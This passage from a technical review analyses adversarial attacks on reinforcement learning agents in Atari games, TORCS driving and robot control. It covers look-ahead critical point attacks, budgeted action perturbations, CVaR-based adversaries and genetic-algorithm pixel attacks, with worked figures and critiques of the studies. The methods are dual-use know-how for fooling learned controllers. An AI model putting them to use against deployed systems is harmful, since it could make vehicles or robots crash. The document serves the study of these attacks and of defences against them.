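| Six actions, N = 5, M = 5 | 7,776 | 38,885 |
| 200 angles, N = 2, M = 3 | 40,000 | 120,003 |

Many sequences begin with the same actions, and simulating each shared beginning only once would reduce the third row to 9,335 calls. The number of sequences would still multiply by six with every extra step, so trying every sequence is practical only when one or two wrong actions are enough. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) lists both of Sun and colleagues' attacks as requiring a trained model and then one forward pass. That is accurate for their antagonist attack, which trains an attacker, but the critical point attack needs hundreds of passes at every step.

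Sun and colleagues call full enumeration a simple option and allow other planning methods, such as the sampling search from the enchanting attack. An attacker could also follow gradients. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker trains a substitute for the victim and a one-step prediction model on recorded demonstrations. It then computes how a small change to the observation would alter the substitute's action and therefore the predicted next observation. It takes a fixed number of gradient steps instead of checking a list of candidate actions. This attacker perturbs every control step, so it would need a separate timing rule to make its attack sparse.

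### How few steps were enough?

In Pong and Breakout, Sun and colleagues defined the danger of a state as

$$T(s) = p(s)\cdot\delta(s)$$

where δ(s) measures how far the paddle is from the ball, and p(s) is how likely the ball is to be heading for the edge that the paddle defends (the bottom of the screen in Breakout, the right side in Pong). They don't explain how they compute p. Since one wrong move was not enough to make the paddle miss, they set N = 2. They set M = 2 as well, because in these games the effect shows immediately.

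The two-step attack sharply reduced the victim's return only when Δ was between 9 and 56 in Pong, and between 23 and 43 in Breakout. When Δ was lower, the attacker struck at moments when the damage was small, and when it was higher, the attacker struggled to find any moment that qualified. In TORCS, where T has a different scale, a one-step attack worked best at a Δ of about 0.82 over 2,000 episodes, and it usually ended in a collision or a loss of control. The attacker has to find these values by trial, as it did with β for the strategically-timed attack, but it can now control the length of a burst.

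Sun and colleagues also tested whether the model identifies the right moments to attack. For one drive of the TORCS victim, they scored each possible angle at each step and marked scores above 0.5 as dangerous. They then ran the same attacks in the simulator to see which made the car crash. The predictions identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the attacks caused a crash. If only one attack in five did, a rule that always predicted "safe" would be right 80% of the time. They give no separate figures for missed crashes and false alarms, and the test seems to cover a single drive.

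The comparison with the strategically-timed attack depends on which numbers one uses. Sun and colleagues introduce their attack by setting its one or two steps against the 25% of steps that Lin and colleagues reported for "the same applications". But of Pong, Breakout and TORCS, only Pong was among Lin and colleagues' five games. Sun and colleagues' own runs of the strategically-timed attack show a smaller gap in the two games:

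| Victim's task | Critical point attack | Strategically-timed attack, same experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 steps | 6 steps (9.0%) |
| Breakout | 2 steps | 5 steps (4.5%) |
| TORCS | 1 step | about 80 steps (20%) |

Looking ahead cut the number of attacked steps to a third in one game and two fifths in the other. If the 25% figure had held for Pong, the strategically-timed attack would have needed about 17 steps, which is more than eight times as many as the look-ahead attack needed, instead of three times as many.

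It is also unclear how much of the gap in the games comes from better timing. When Sun and colleagues plotted the two scores over the same stretch of play, both marked similar moments. Part of the gap may come from the choice of actions, because the critical point attack chooses its two forced actions together, while the strategically-timed attack forces the agent's least preferred action each time.

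The effect of timing was much clearer in TORCS. The strategically-timed attack concentrated on steps 65 to 95, when the car was going straight. The critical point attack favoured steps 105 to 135, near a corner, where the car was unstable and a wrong turn was hard to correct. One attack at the right moment had as much effect as about 80 at other times.

### What the attacker needs beforehand

The low step counts exclude the frames needed to train and test the prediction model. Sun and colleagues trained each model on about 20 million frames and tested it on another 5 million. Oh and colleagues used about 500,000 training frames per game for the harder task of predicting whole images. At the 15 frames per second they used, 500,000 frames are about nine hours of play and 20 million are about 15 days, although a simulator runs much faster.

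The attack may not need so much data. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) also plans its perturbations with a learned prediction model, but against several agents that jointly control a simulated robot. In one environment, an attack using a model trained for one pass over 200,000 samples was about as strong as attacks using models trained on a million samples, even for 100 passes. That is a different task, and Sun and colleagues don't report how their own attack performs with less data.

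The kind of training data also matters, because forced actions take the game into states that a good player rarely reaches. A model trained only on good play would predict poorly there. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* therefore collects its samples with a random policy, and Oh and colleagues made their player choose a random action 30% of the time. Sun and colleagues used data from the victim's own training, which presumably included plenty of early mistakes. An outside attacker would have to obtain those records or train a similar agent.

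For the Atari games, the attacker also reads the game's memory. T needs the position of the ball, which a screen image doesn't give directly, so Sun and colleagues had the model predict the contents of the console's memory instead of the next image. This avoids the trouble that Oh and colleagues had with small objects, but it assumes the attacker has access to the game's internal state. The baseline also requires the victim's action in a predicted state. Since the victim takes images as input, it can't act on predicted memory directly, and Sun and colleagues don't explain how they obtain its action. This problem doesn't arise in TORCS, where the victim and the model use the same sensor readings.

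The attacker also needs the victim's policy to simulate the victim's later actions and compute the perturbations, so the attack as Sun and colleagues ran it requires white-box access.

The most restrictive requirement is probably T, which has to be written by hand. Sun and colleagues tried using the reward instead, since the attacker wants to lower it, but found that the predicted reward became inaccurate as the number of simulated steps grew, though they give no figures. Pong adds another difficulty because the reward changes only when someone scores. Two steps ahead, the paddle may already be in a hopeless position while the reward is still zero in every simulated future.

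The TORCS reward shows another weakness. For a car with speed v, heading angle α and distance d from the centre of the road, it is

$$r = v\cos\alpha - v\,d$$

A car driving straight at speed 100 and at distance 0.5 from the centre earns a reward of 50, the same as a car driving straight at speed 50 in the exact centre. The first car is close to danger and the second is only slow, so an attacker who looked only at the reward could not tell them apart. Distance from the centre does distinguish them, but choosing that measure requires knowledge of driving.

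Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less is More* that hand-designed metrics and hand-tuned thresholds like these limit the attack in more complex traffic. At a busy junction, for example, the danger depends on the other cars, and distance from the centre of the road is a poor measure of it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and developed their antagonist attack partly to remove it.

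An attacker can also keep the planning but learn the score. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for attacks on teams of cooperating agents. It measures an attack by the total fall in Q-value over the first attacked step and several follow-up steps. Q-values include later rewards, so they can fall before a point is lost. Measuring the fall at every step would require too many trial runs in the environment, so a Transformer, a type of neural network for sequences, predicts it. The attack is then more likely to start at steps where the predicted fall is larger. This method compares moments with one another and needs neither a hand-written T nor a fixed Δ, although a temperature setting still controls how strongly it favours steps with a larger predicted fall.

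## What changes when the budget limits total perturbation size instead of the number of moments?

Under a cap on attacked steps, every perturbation costs the attacker the same, however large it is within the limit on perturbation size. Under a cap on total perturbation, the attacker pays for size, and can put the whole budget into one large change or spread it over hundreds of small ones. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem for an attacker who alters observations as

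$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert_2^2} \leq B$$

where B is the total budget. The on-off switches $k_t$ have disappeared. The attacker now chooses a size for each step, which is a continuous quantity, and leaves a step alone by choosing zero.

An $\ell_2$ budget favours spreading changes over many steps because it limits the sum of their squared sizes. With B = 1 and 100 steps, the attacker can make one change of size 1 or 100 changes of size 0.1. If the budget instead capped the plain sum of the sizes (the $\ell_1$ norm), the 100 changes could only have size 0.01 each.

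The best allocation also depends on how damage grows with size. Suppose the attacker can change two equally dangerous steps, and the sizes of the changes can total at most 2. If damage grows with the square root of size, two changes of size 1 do 2 damage, while one change of size 2 does 1.41. If changes smaller than 2 have no effect, splitting the budget does no damage. A cap on the number of attacked steps resembles this second case, because every successful attack uses the same amount of the budget.

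### Perturbing actions with a myopic or a look-ahead attack

In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues perturb the victim's actions instead of its observations. The victim chooses an action $a_t$, such as the thrust of two engines, and the game carries out $a_t + \delta_t$. The attacker doesn't have to fool a network, so even a small perturbation has some effect.

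Their myopic attack has a separate budget b at each step:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta_t \rVert_p \leq b}\ \left[\, r(s_t, a_t + \delta_t) + \sum_{i > t} r(s_i, a_i) \right]$$

Here r is the reward, and the norm p measures size across the victim's controls. The formula counts later rewards, but the attacker doesn't plan any later perturbations. The look-ahead attack plans a whole window of H steps under one budget B:

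$$\min_{\delta_t, \dots, \delta_{t+H}}\ \left[\, \sum_{i=t}^{t+H} r(s_i, a_i + \delta_i) + \sum_{i > t+H} r(s_i, a_i) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left\lVert \left(\lVert \delta_t \rVert_p, \dots, \lVert \delta_{t+H} \rVert_p\right) \right\rVert_q \leq B$$

The second norm, q, measures perturbation size across time. In both attacks, the attacker replaces the reward with an output of the victim's network. This output is the Q-value for a double DQN, a variant of the DQN. For a victim trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns a policy directly, the attacker uses the probability the policy gives to an action and assumes that likely actions are good.

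The myopic attacker moves the action a little in the direction that lowers this stand-in, then shrinks the change until it fits within b. The look-ahead attacker does the following at every step:

1. Copy the victim and the environment, and bring the copy to the current state by replaying all earlier actions.
2. Simulate the rest of the window, computing an unlimited perturbation at each simulated step.
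3. Take the sizes of these perturbations and project them onto the budget B, which gives each step its own allowance.
4. Shrink each perturbation to its allowance and apply only the first one to the real game.
5. Subtract its size from B, shorten the window by one step, and plan again.

When the window runs out, both B and H return to their starting values.

The projection in step 3 determines the timing. Suppose the unlimited sizes over five steps are 5, 1, 1, 1 and 4, and B = 3. An $\ell_1$ projection subtracts the same amount from each size and sets anything negative to zero, so the allowances are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 1. An $\ell_2$ projection scales all five sizes by the same factor, to about 2.26, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 and 1.81. These allowances add up to more than 3, but the attacker subtracts the plain size of each perturbation from the budget after applying it, so the total applied never exceeds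 3.

This mixture of rules makes the $\ell_2$ version perturb early steps more, even when all steps are equally vulnerable. With five such steps, the $\ell_1$ version perturbs each by 0.6, exactly like a myopic attacker with b = B/H. The $\ell_2$ version produces sizes of about 1.34, 0.83, 0.48, 0.25 and 0.10, so it uses most of the budget on the first two steps.

The look-ahead is also weaker than its name implies because, according to the pseudocode, the simulated copy advances with the victim's unaltered actions. The attacker sees where the victim would go if left alone, not where the planned perturbations would take it. A critical point attacker instead simulates the wrong moves themselves.

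### What the look-ahead attacker needs, and what it achieves

Lee and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the victim's action stream, knows its network and has a copy of its training environment. The copy uses the same random seed as the real environment, so the attacker can also foresee chance events. This avoids the errors of a learned prediction model, but few attackers outside a simulator would have such a copy. Replaying earlier steps to reach the current state is also slow, adding up to about half a million simulated steps over a 1,000-step episode. Lee and colleagues suggest reading the current state directly instead.

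*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes LcBT, a later black-box method by Luo and colleagues that uses tree search to find action perturbations without access to the victim's network.

The experiments used windows of 5 and 10 steps. The myopic attacker had a budget of b = B/H at every step, so that the total budgets were equal, and a third attacker applied random perturbations of the same size.

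| Task | Victim | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | PPO | 3, 4, 5 | At B = 3 and H = 5, only the look-ahead attack lowered the return; at 5 the myopic attack had a visible effect and the look-ahead attack a severe one |
| Lunar Lander | Double DQN | 3, 4, 5 | Look-ahead strongest, then myopic, then random; more damage than with PPO |
| Bipedal Walker | PPO | 7, 8, 9 | Look-ahead generally stronger; myopic sometimes effective |
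| Bipedal Walker | Double DQN | 3, 4, 5 | Same order as in Lunar Lander; more damage than with PPO |
| Hopper | PPO | 2, 3, 4 | Myopic attack lowered the median return but failed in some episodes |
| Half-Cheetah | PPO | 2, 3, 4 | Even B = 2 was enough for the myopic attack; look-ahead still stronger |
| Walker | PPO | 2, 3, 4 | Smaller effects, especially at B = 2 |

In Lunar Lander, the 10-step window generally did less harm than the 5-step window with the same B, since the attacker had to spread the budget over twice as many steps. A longer window helped the attacker in some other settings. How the victim fails also matters. The attacked PPO lander kept firing its engines and hovered, losing reward over a long time, while the double DQN lander crashed at once, ending the episode.

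Each setting covers only ten episodes, so small differences mean little. The look-ahead attack consistently did better, but it is less clear that foresight was the reason. The $\ell_2$ version concentrates its budget early in each window even when looking ahead finds nothing useful, and a stronger push every few steps might do more harm than a weak push at every step. A baseline that spent all of B on every fifth step would help separate the two explanations, but Lee and colleagues did not include one.

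### Does the look-ahead attack become sparse?

A limit on total perturbation size can still produce an attack that is sparse in time, but the sparse version is weaker. With the $\ell_1$ projection across time, the attack on the double DQN victims came in separate spikes, and in a plotted episode of Lunar Lander with PPO, it stopped after about 30 steps. With the $\ell_2$ projection, the attacker kept perturbing throughout and did more damage.

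Lee and colleagues attribute this to the victim's ability to recover. The $\ell_1$ attacks tended to switch off the lander's vertical thruster, but the victim could often fire it again in time to avoid a crash. Under continuous interference, it had no time to do so. Concentrating the perturbation also has diminishing returns, presumably because an engine can only be pushed so far from its intended setting. The exception was PPO in Bipedal Walker, where both projections spread the attack over time.

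However, the test provides little evidence about choosing a few moments in an episode, because the budget resets after every window. With B = 3 and H = 5, an attacker can use a total of 60 over 100 steps, but can't save unused budget from one window for a more dangerous moment in the next.

### A budget on how much luck can change

*ACReL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) has a budget for the whole episode, which limits how much the adversary can change the probabilities of the next states. The adversary can only change the odds of states that were already possible. The victim is not fixed, because it trains together with the adversary to become a cautious agent.

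Each change is a factor. If the adversary raises the chance of a slip from 0.1 to 0.5, the factor for the slip is 5, and the factor for no slip is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The adversary starts with a budget η, may never use a factor above what remains, and after each step divides the budget by the factor of the state that occurred:

$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t}{\delta_t(s_{t+1})}$$

With η = 25, the budget falls to 5 if the slip happens and rises to 45 if it doesn't. The adversary can't build up its budget at will, because the budget rises only when the outcome the adversary made more likely doesn't happen.

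The rule comes from Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. They proved that such a budget is equivalent to a measure from finance, the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). At level α, CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. For returns, their result reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(\text{return}) = \min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\left[\text{return}\right]$$

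where $\hat{P}$ denotes the altered probabilities and the minimum runs over all changes within the budget. The factors multiply along an episode, so the budget lets the adversary make any one course of events at most η times as likely as before. It does the most harm by raising the worst episodes to that limit until they take up all the probability. Those episodes originally made up a share 1/η, so the expected return becomes their average.

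Suppose an agent's return is −1 with 10% probability and 1 otherwise. With η = 2, the adversary doubles the probability of the bad outcome to 20%, so the expected return is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. The worst half of the original episodes consists of the 10% that returned −1 and another 40% that returned 1, so its average return is also (−0.1 + 0.4)/0.5 = 0.6.

Chow and colleagues also proposed a step-by-step recursion for CVaR that adds the remaining risk level to the state, much as the step-count recursion adds the remaining budget. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this recursion can fail to find the best policy, no matter how finely the risk levels are divided. It remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy, which is the case for an attacker facing a fixed victim. The equivalence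 above still holds because it doesn't depend on the recursion. But Godbout and colleagues used a method from Chow and colleagues to compute the "true optimal" paths they judged their agents against, so those paths may not all be optimal.

### Spending early or saving for the lava

Godbout and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with a strip of lava between the start and the goal. The reward is −0.035 for each step, 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava, and an episode lasts at most 40 steps. The agent makes a random move with probability 0.1. The adversary receives the agent's position, the probabilities of the four moves and its own remaining budget, and it alters those probabilities.

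The adversary had a budget of 1, 25 or 100, corresponding to all episodes, the worst 4% and the worst 1%. With a budget of 1, it can't change anything. Agents trained with larger budgets learned to walk further from the lava, although in one or two of the ten training runs for each budget, the agent never learned to reach the goal.

Even a large budget has to be used carefully. If the random move is equally likely in each of the four directions, an unintended push in one particular direction has a probability of 0.025. A budget of 25 can raise this to at most 0.625. A budget of 100 can make the push certain, but that uses a factor of 40 and leaves a factor of 2.5, which would raise the probability of a second such push to only 0.0625.

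The adversaries were most active at the start of an episode, which is next to the lava. With a larger budget they interfered less in the safe middle of the grid, where the chance of a wrong move dropped below the natural 0.1, and this let them recover some budget. The three single episodes that Godbout and colleagues illustrate went differently:

- The adversary spent everything early and pushed the agent into the lava.
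- It spent everything early, the agent escaped, and the rest of the episode ran undisturbed.
- It spent much of its budget early but kept some back. On the way it even made the agent's intended move more likely, then used the remainder to push the agent next to the lava just before the goal.

In the third episode, the attacker behaves as one would hope, given that it knows its remaining budget. There are no figures for how often each pattern occurred or how much saving budget added to the damage, so the episodes show only that training can produce this behaviour.

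### What carries over to attacks on observations

Tracking the remaining budget is still useful, because its value doesn't depend on what the attacker perturbs. Whether to spread the budget depends on the victim. A DQN plays the same move until the change to its screen is large enough to make another move look better, so small perturbations are often wasted. A victim with continuous controls reacts slightly even to a small change, so spreading the budget may help, as it did for Lee and colleagues.

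Kumar and colleagues treated the two kinds of victim accordingly. Against DQNs, they perturbed an observation only if the Q-value of the action they could induce was sufficiently far below that of the best action, which brings back a threshold rule under a total-size budget. Against a victim that controls a car's acceleration, they minimised

$$Q(o, \pi(o + \delta_t)) + \lambda \lVert \delta_t \rVert_2^2$$

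where o is the true observation and λ sets the price of size. The attacker can then use a small perturbation at a minor moment and a large one at a critical moment.

They also proved a guarantee for victims that add random noise to their own observations. If such a victim wins with probability p, then under any attack with total size B it still wins with probability at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

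where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.9 and B = σ, this is about 0.61. The timing of the attack doesn't appear in the formula. In the worst case behind the proof, the attacker spends the whole budget on the first observation, in a game built so that this observation decides the outcome. The guarantee was useful in one-round Pong but did not scale to full games.

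The CVaR link doesn't carry over directly. An ACReL adversary can't cause an event that had zero probability, but an observation attacker can make a DQN play a move it would never have chosen. If the game doesn't randomise moves, the attack raises that move's probability from zero, which no finite η allows. An agent trained to do well in its worst 1% of episodes therefore has no guarantee against even one forced action.

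## What does a genetic algorithm choose, and what picks the frames?

*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019, revised 2020) uses a genetic algorithm to choose which pixels to change within a single frame and what values to give them. The attack perturbs only a handful of frames, which it picks by applying a fixed threshold to the victim's action probabilities, much as the strategically-timed attack does. The genetic algorithm plays no part in the timing, although genetic algorithms are a standard tool for searching long strings of yes-or-no choices, and Lin and colleagues wrote the timing problem in that form, with one yes-or-no variable per step.

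Qu and colleagues wanted to know how little it takes to fool a victim, so they restricted the attacker in three ways. The attacker has black-box access to the victim and can see its action probabilities. It may change only a few pixels, or in the extreme case one. It attacks only frames that seem to matter.

### Searching inside one frame

Perturbation size here means the number of changed pixels, and not how far any of them moves. Let o be the action the victim would choose on the clean frame $s_t$. The attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

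$$\max_{\delta_t}\ \left[\max_{e \neq o}\ \pi(s_t + \delta_t, e) - \pi(s_t + \delta_t, o)\right]$$

This value is the probability of the best other action minus the probability of the original action, both measured on the altered frame. Suppose the victim assigns probability 0.70 to moving left and 0.20 to the next most likely action, so the value starts at −0.50. If changing one pixel shifts these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.45, the value becomes +0.10.

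A positive value means that some action now has a higher probability than o. A deterministic victim, which always plays its most probable action, therefore plays a different action. A victim that samples its action from the probabilities only becomes less likely to play o, and in the example it would still move left 35% of the time.

An 84 × 84 image has 7,056 pixels, and with 256 grey levels there are about 1.8 million ways to overwrite one of them. A black-box attacker has no gradient to help find the best one. Evolutionary search suits this case because it needs only a score for each candidate. In the general scheme described in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the search keeps a population of candidates, picks parents by their scores, recombines and mutates them to produce offspring, and keeps the better ones for the next round. The one-pixel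 attack on image classifiers searches over pixel coordinates and values in this way.

In the minimalistic attack, the search on one frame goes roughly like this:

1. Start with 10 candidate perturbations, each a list of pixel positions and values.
2. Apply each candidate to the frame, run the victim and compute the value above.
3. Select the best fifth, which is two candidates.
4. Refill the population by mixing selected candidates (crossover) and altering some entries at random (mutation).
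5. Stop as soon as a candidate's value is positive, or after 400 evaluations.

If every round evaluates all ten candidates, 400 evaluations allow 40 rounds. For a single pixel, that covers about 0.02% of the possible changes.

### Picking the frames by entropy

The attacker decides whether to start this search at all by computing the entropy of the victim's action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

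$$H(s_t) = -\sum_{a} \pi(s_t, a)\,\ln \pi(s_t, a)$$

Entropy is 0 when the victim assigns all probability to one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. Low entropy suggests that the choice of action matters for the victim, so the attacker perturbs the frame only when the entropy is below a fixed threshold.

Some made-up Breakout frames show how this works. The game's four actions are stay, fire, left and right. For comparison, the last column gives the action-preference score of the strategically-timed attack.

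| Frame | Stay | Fire | Left | Right | Entropy | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball about to pass on the left | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Ball high on the screen | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 1.38 | 0.04 |
| Paddle already in the right place | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Slight reason to move left | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 1.07 | 0.50 |

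With a threshold of 0.9, the attacker attacks when the ball is about to pass and when the paddle is in place. Both scores select the first frame and not the second. They differ on the other two because entropy depends on the whole distribution, while the preference score compares only the highest and lowest probabilities.

As a timing rule, the entropy threshold has the same weaknesses as the strategically-timed attack. It uses only the current step and does not account for the remaining budget. For a DQN whose Q-values go through a softmax, it would also depend on the scale of the rewards.

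### What a single pixel did

Qu and colleagues tested the attack on six Atari games, against victims trained with four algorithms, over 30 runs. In the best-known result, on Breakout, the attacker cut the DQN victim's score by 94%, from 224 to 13.7, by changing one pixel in about 6 of 535 frames (1.1%). One pixel is about 0.014% of an 84 × 84 image.

This is a striking result for an attacker without gradients, and it shows that attacking a few frames can be enough even when the perturbation is tiny. It is unclear how much of the damage is due to the entropy rule. Measuring that would require making six attacks on frames chosen in some other way, because six bad moves at other points might also make the DQN collapse.

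Six attacks is also few compared with the results of Sun and colleagues, who needed at least two attacked steps to make the paddle miss once. Breakout gives the player five lives, so if the 535 frames are a whole game, six attacks are little more than one per life. However, Sun and colleagues attacked A3C agents, and a DQN may be worse at recovering from positions it rarely reaches in its own play.

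The attack still needs the victim's action probabilities, which many deployed systems would not reveal. If an attacker could see only the victim's chosen actions, the entropy rule would have no score for timing the attack, and the genetic algorithm would have no gradual measure of progress within a frame.

### Does a changed action cost the victim anything?

Qu and colleagues go a step further than the changed action and argue that it lowers the victim's return. That holds only under conditions that games often break. If the victim plays optimally and the attacker makes it play e instead of o for one step, the expected loss is

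$$Q^*(s_t, o) - Q^*(s_t, e)$$

This can't be negative, because o is the best action, but it is zero whenever e is just as good. A victim that plays imperfectly may even gain if the attacker happens to steer it away from a mistake.

Breakout has an extreme case. The fire button only launches a new ball, so while a ball is in play, firing does the same thing as staying put. In the table's frame where the paddle is already in the right place, the victim gives 0.50 to staying and 0.48 to firing. The objective therefore starts at −0.02, and almost any useful pixel change will make it positive. The search then counts as a success, but the victim presses fire and the game continues as before. The entropy rule selected this frame because the victim put 0.98 of its probability on actions that don't move the paddle.

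Actions can also be equally good when no two buttons do the same thing. Qu and colleagues note that in Pong, attacks while the ball is far away matter little because the victim has time to correct its position.

The objective makes this worse because it rewards whichever other action is easiest to induce. The genetic algorithm therefore tends to produce the victim's second choice, which for a good player is often nearly as good as the first. In contrast, Lin and colleagues force the least preferred action, and Sun and colleagues force the one with the worst predicted outcome. An attacker could choose a harmful action and search for pixels that make the victim prefer it to all others, but this requires a larger change in the victim's output and may need more pixels or more evaluations.

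This means that how often the pixel search changes the agent's actions is a poor measure of damage. It doesn't contradict the Breakout scores, which count actual losses.

### Reusing a perturbation on the next frame

Four hundred evaluations per frame is a lot when the game runs in real time. An Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame at 60 frames per second makes 15 decisions a second, so an attacker would have to run the victim's network 6,000 times a second to complete a full search for each decision. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that some existing attacks are too slow to fool a policy in real time. The search time doesn't affect the attack in a simulator that pauses until the search is finished.

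Qu and colleagues shorten the search with a warm start. Consecutive frames of a game look much alike, so a pixel that fooled the victim in one frame may fool it again in the next, or come close. The attacker adds the best perturbation from the previous attacked frame to the initial population for the new one, then runs the algorithm as usual. If the old perturbation still works, the search ends in the first round. The warm start should help less when attacks are less frequent, because the screen has more time to change between them.

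Qu, Ong and Gupta (2021), in *Frame-Correlation Transfers Trigger Economical Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, developed this idea into three kinds of transfer, again with a genetic algorithm, four trained victims and six Atari games. The three are anterior case transfer, random projection-based transfer and principal components-based transfer. The first name suggests reuse from an earlier frame. The other two refer to standard ways of compressing an image into a short list of numbers, so that comparing a new frame with stored ones takes less computation. A random projection multiplies the image by a fixed random matrix. Principal components are the directions in which a collection of images varies most, and finding them takes more computation.

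The three differ in how much computation they need, and Qu, Ong and Gupta report a trade-off between the complexity of the transfer and the strength of the attack. Computation time often fell to nearly zero, which would remove the main practical objection to a gradient-free attack. But this speeds up only the choice of pixels, so the attacker still needs another rule for when to attack.

The idea that perturbations carry over between frames has some independent support. Korkmaz found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs* that the directions in which game-playing policies are most sensitive are correlated even between different games. A correlation between neighbouring frames of one game should be more likely still. But these directions span the whole input, so the finding may not apply to perturbations of single pixels.

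### The pixel search as a test problem

*Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice* (Hou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reuses the minimalistic attack as one of three test problems for evolutionary algorithms that learn from earlier searches. The attacker can change four pixels, each described by two coordinates and a value, so a candidate has 12 numbers. The population is again 10, with up to 1,000 evaluations. The victims, trained with ACKTR, play BeamRider, Q*bert and Seaquest.

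In the BeamRider example, an enemy is directly in front of the player's ship, and without the perturbation the victim would fire and score. With the perturbation, the victim moves aside as if a bullet were coming and misses the chance to score.

For each game, the attacker has a store of 1,000 frames with finished attacks, and has to attack one new frame. Only some stored frames are useful. Hou and colleagues count a stored frame as related if at least 60% of the candidates in its final population speed up the attack on the new frame, and they set the share of related frames to 24%, 14% or 4%. The table gives the generation in which the search first succeeded, in that order, for four of their seven algorithms:

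| Game | Plain genetic algorithm | Seeded once from the store (EKT) | AMTEA | sTrEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 61 / 49 / 69 | 33 / 40 / 44 | 9 / 11 / 15 | 8 / 8 / 13 |
| Q*bert | 42 / 45 / 40 | 30 / 32 / 37 | 7 / 11 / 15 | 6 / 9 / 17 |
| Seaquest | 85 / 86 / none | 57 / 43 / 51 | 5 / 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 / 5 |

EKT adds stored solutions to the starting population, much like the warm start. AMTEA and sTrEO fit probability models to the stored solutions and use those models throughout the search. Seeding the starting population helped every time, by 3 to 43 generations, but using the models throughout the search helped far more.

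The plain algorithm ignores the store, so its three figures for each game should agree. In BeamRider they range from 49 to 69 even with 30 repetitions, so small differences elsewhere in the table mean little.

With ten candidates per generation, the plain algorithm needed at least 400 evaluations in every setting, and Qu and colleagues stop their search at 400. The two studies use different victims and different numbers of pixels, but the comparison suggests that an unaided search can easily run out of evaluations on a difficult frame.

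Fewer generations do not necessarily mean a faster attack. AMTEA and sTrEO took longer by the clock to complete 1,000 evaluations than the plain and seeded algorithms, because comparing the new frame with 1,000 old ones takes time. Filling the store also takes up to a million evaluations beforehand. The benchmark begins with a frame already chosen and ends when the action changes, so it measures neither attack timing nor damage.

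### Evolving the set of frames itself

No published attack on a reinforcement learning agent seems to use an evolutionary search to pick which frames to attack. Such a search could use Lin and colleagues' formulation, which encodes the choice of frames as a string of bits with a cap on the number of 1s. It would score each string by the victim's return in an episode played with those attacks, with lower returns being better.

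Hou and colleagues search strings of this type in another of their test problems, the knapsack problem, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. They use 2,000 items, a population of 50 and 5,000 evaluations. A child takes each bit from one parent or the other at random, and mutation flips each bit with a probability set to give an average of one flip per string. A repair step removes items from children that exceed the weight limit.

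These operators work poorly with a small attack budget. In a 400-step episode with five attacks, 395 of the bits are 0, so nearly 99% of flips add an attack and exceed the budget. If two parents share no attacked steps, 38% of their children inherit more than five attacks. A better mutation would move an attack from one step to another, keeping the total at five.

*Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (2021) describes an attack that removes k training examples so that the trained classifier gives a label of the attacker's choosing. Each candidate in its genetic algorithm is a set of exactly k examples from the start, and the two best sets in each generation become the parents of the next. The paper also describes a greedy alternative, which removes the single best example, then the best one to remove along with it, and so on.

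Applied to frames, the greedy method would need 400 + 399 + 398 + 397 + 396 = 1,990 episodes to place five attacks in a game without chance. It fails when the victim misses only after two wrong moves in a row, because it has nothing to go on when it places the first attack. A genetic algorithm scores whole sets, so it can discover such a pair, but it has to stumble on it first. A random set of five steps out of 400 contains a given pair of steps with probability

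$$\frac{5 \cdot 4}{400 \cdot 399} \approx \frac{1}{7{,}980}$$

A population of 50 would probably miss it unless the game has many such pairs. Starting the search from steps with low entropy or high predicted danger would improve the odds if those scores identify the right part of the episode.

Replaying episodes takes most of the computation. With 5,000 evaluations of 400 steps each, the attacker simulates 2 million steps. If the game involves chance and each string needs 30 replays for a reliable average, this rises to 60 million, three times the 20 million frames on which Sun and colleagues trained a prediction model. If the attacker also uses the pixel search for each perturbation, five attacks require 2,000 runs of the victim's network per episode. The attacker can't simply store and reuse the perturbations, because moving an early attack changes every later frame.

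Crossover probably works less well here than in the knapsack problem, where an item keeps its value whatever else is in the bag. The damage from an attack at step 200 may depend heavily on what happened earlier in the episode, so a child that combines one parent's early attacks with the other's late attacks may keep little of either parent's effectiveness.

The resulting schedule would suit only one starting point and couldn't adapt to chance. A real attacker could hardly use it, since they would need to replay the game thousands of times before attacking once. A researcher with a deterministic simulator could still use it to measure how much damage five well-placed attacks can do and how far a threshold rule falls short of that.

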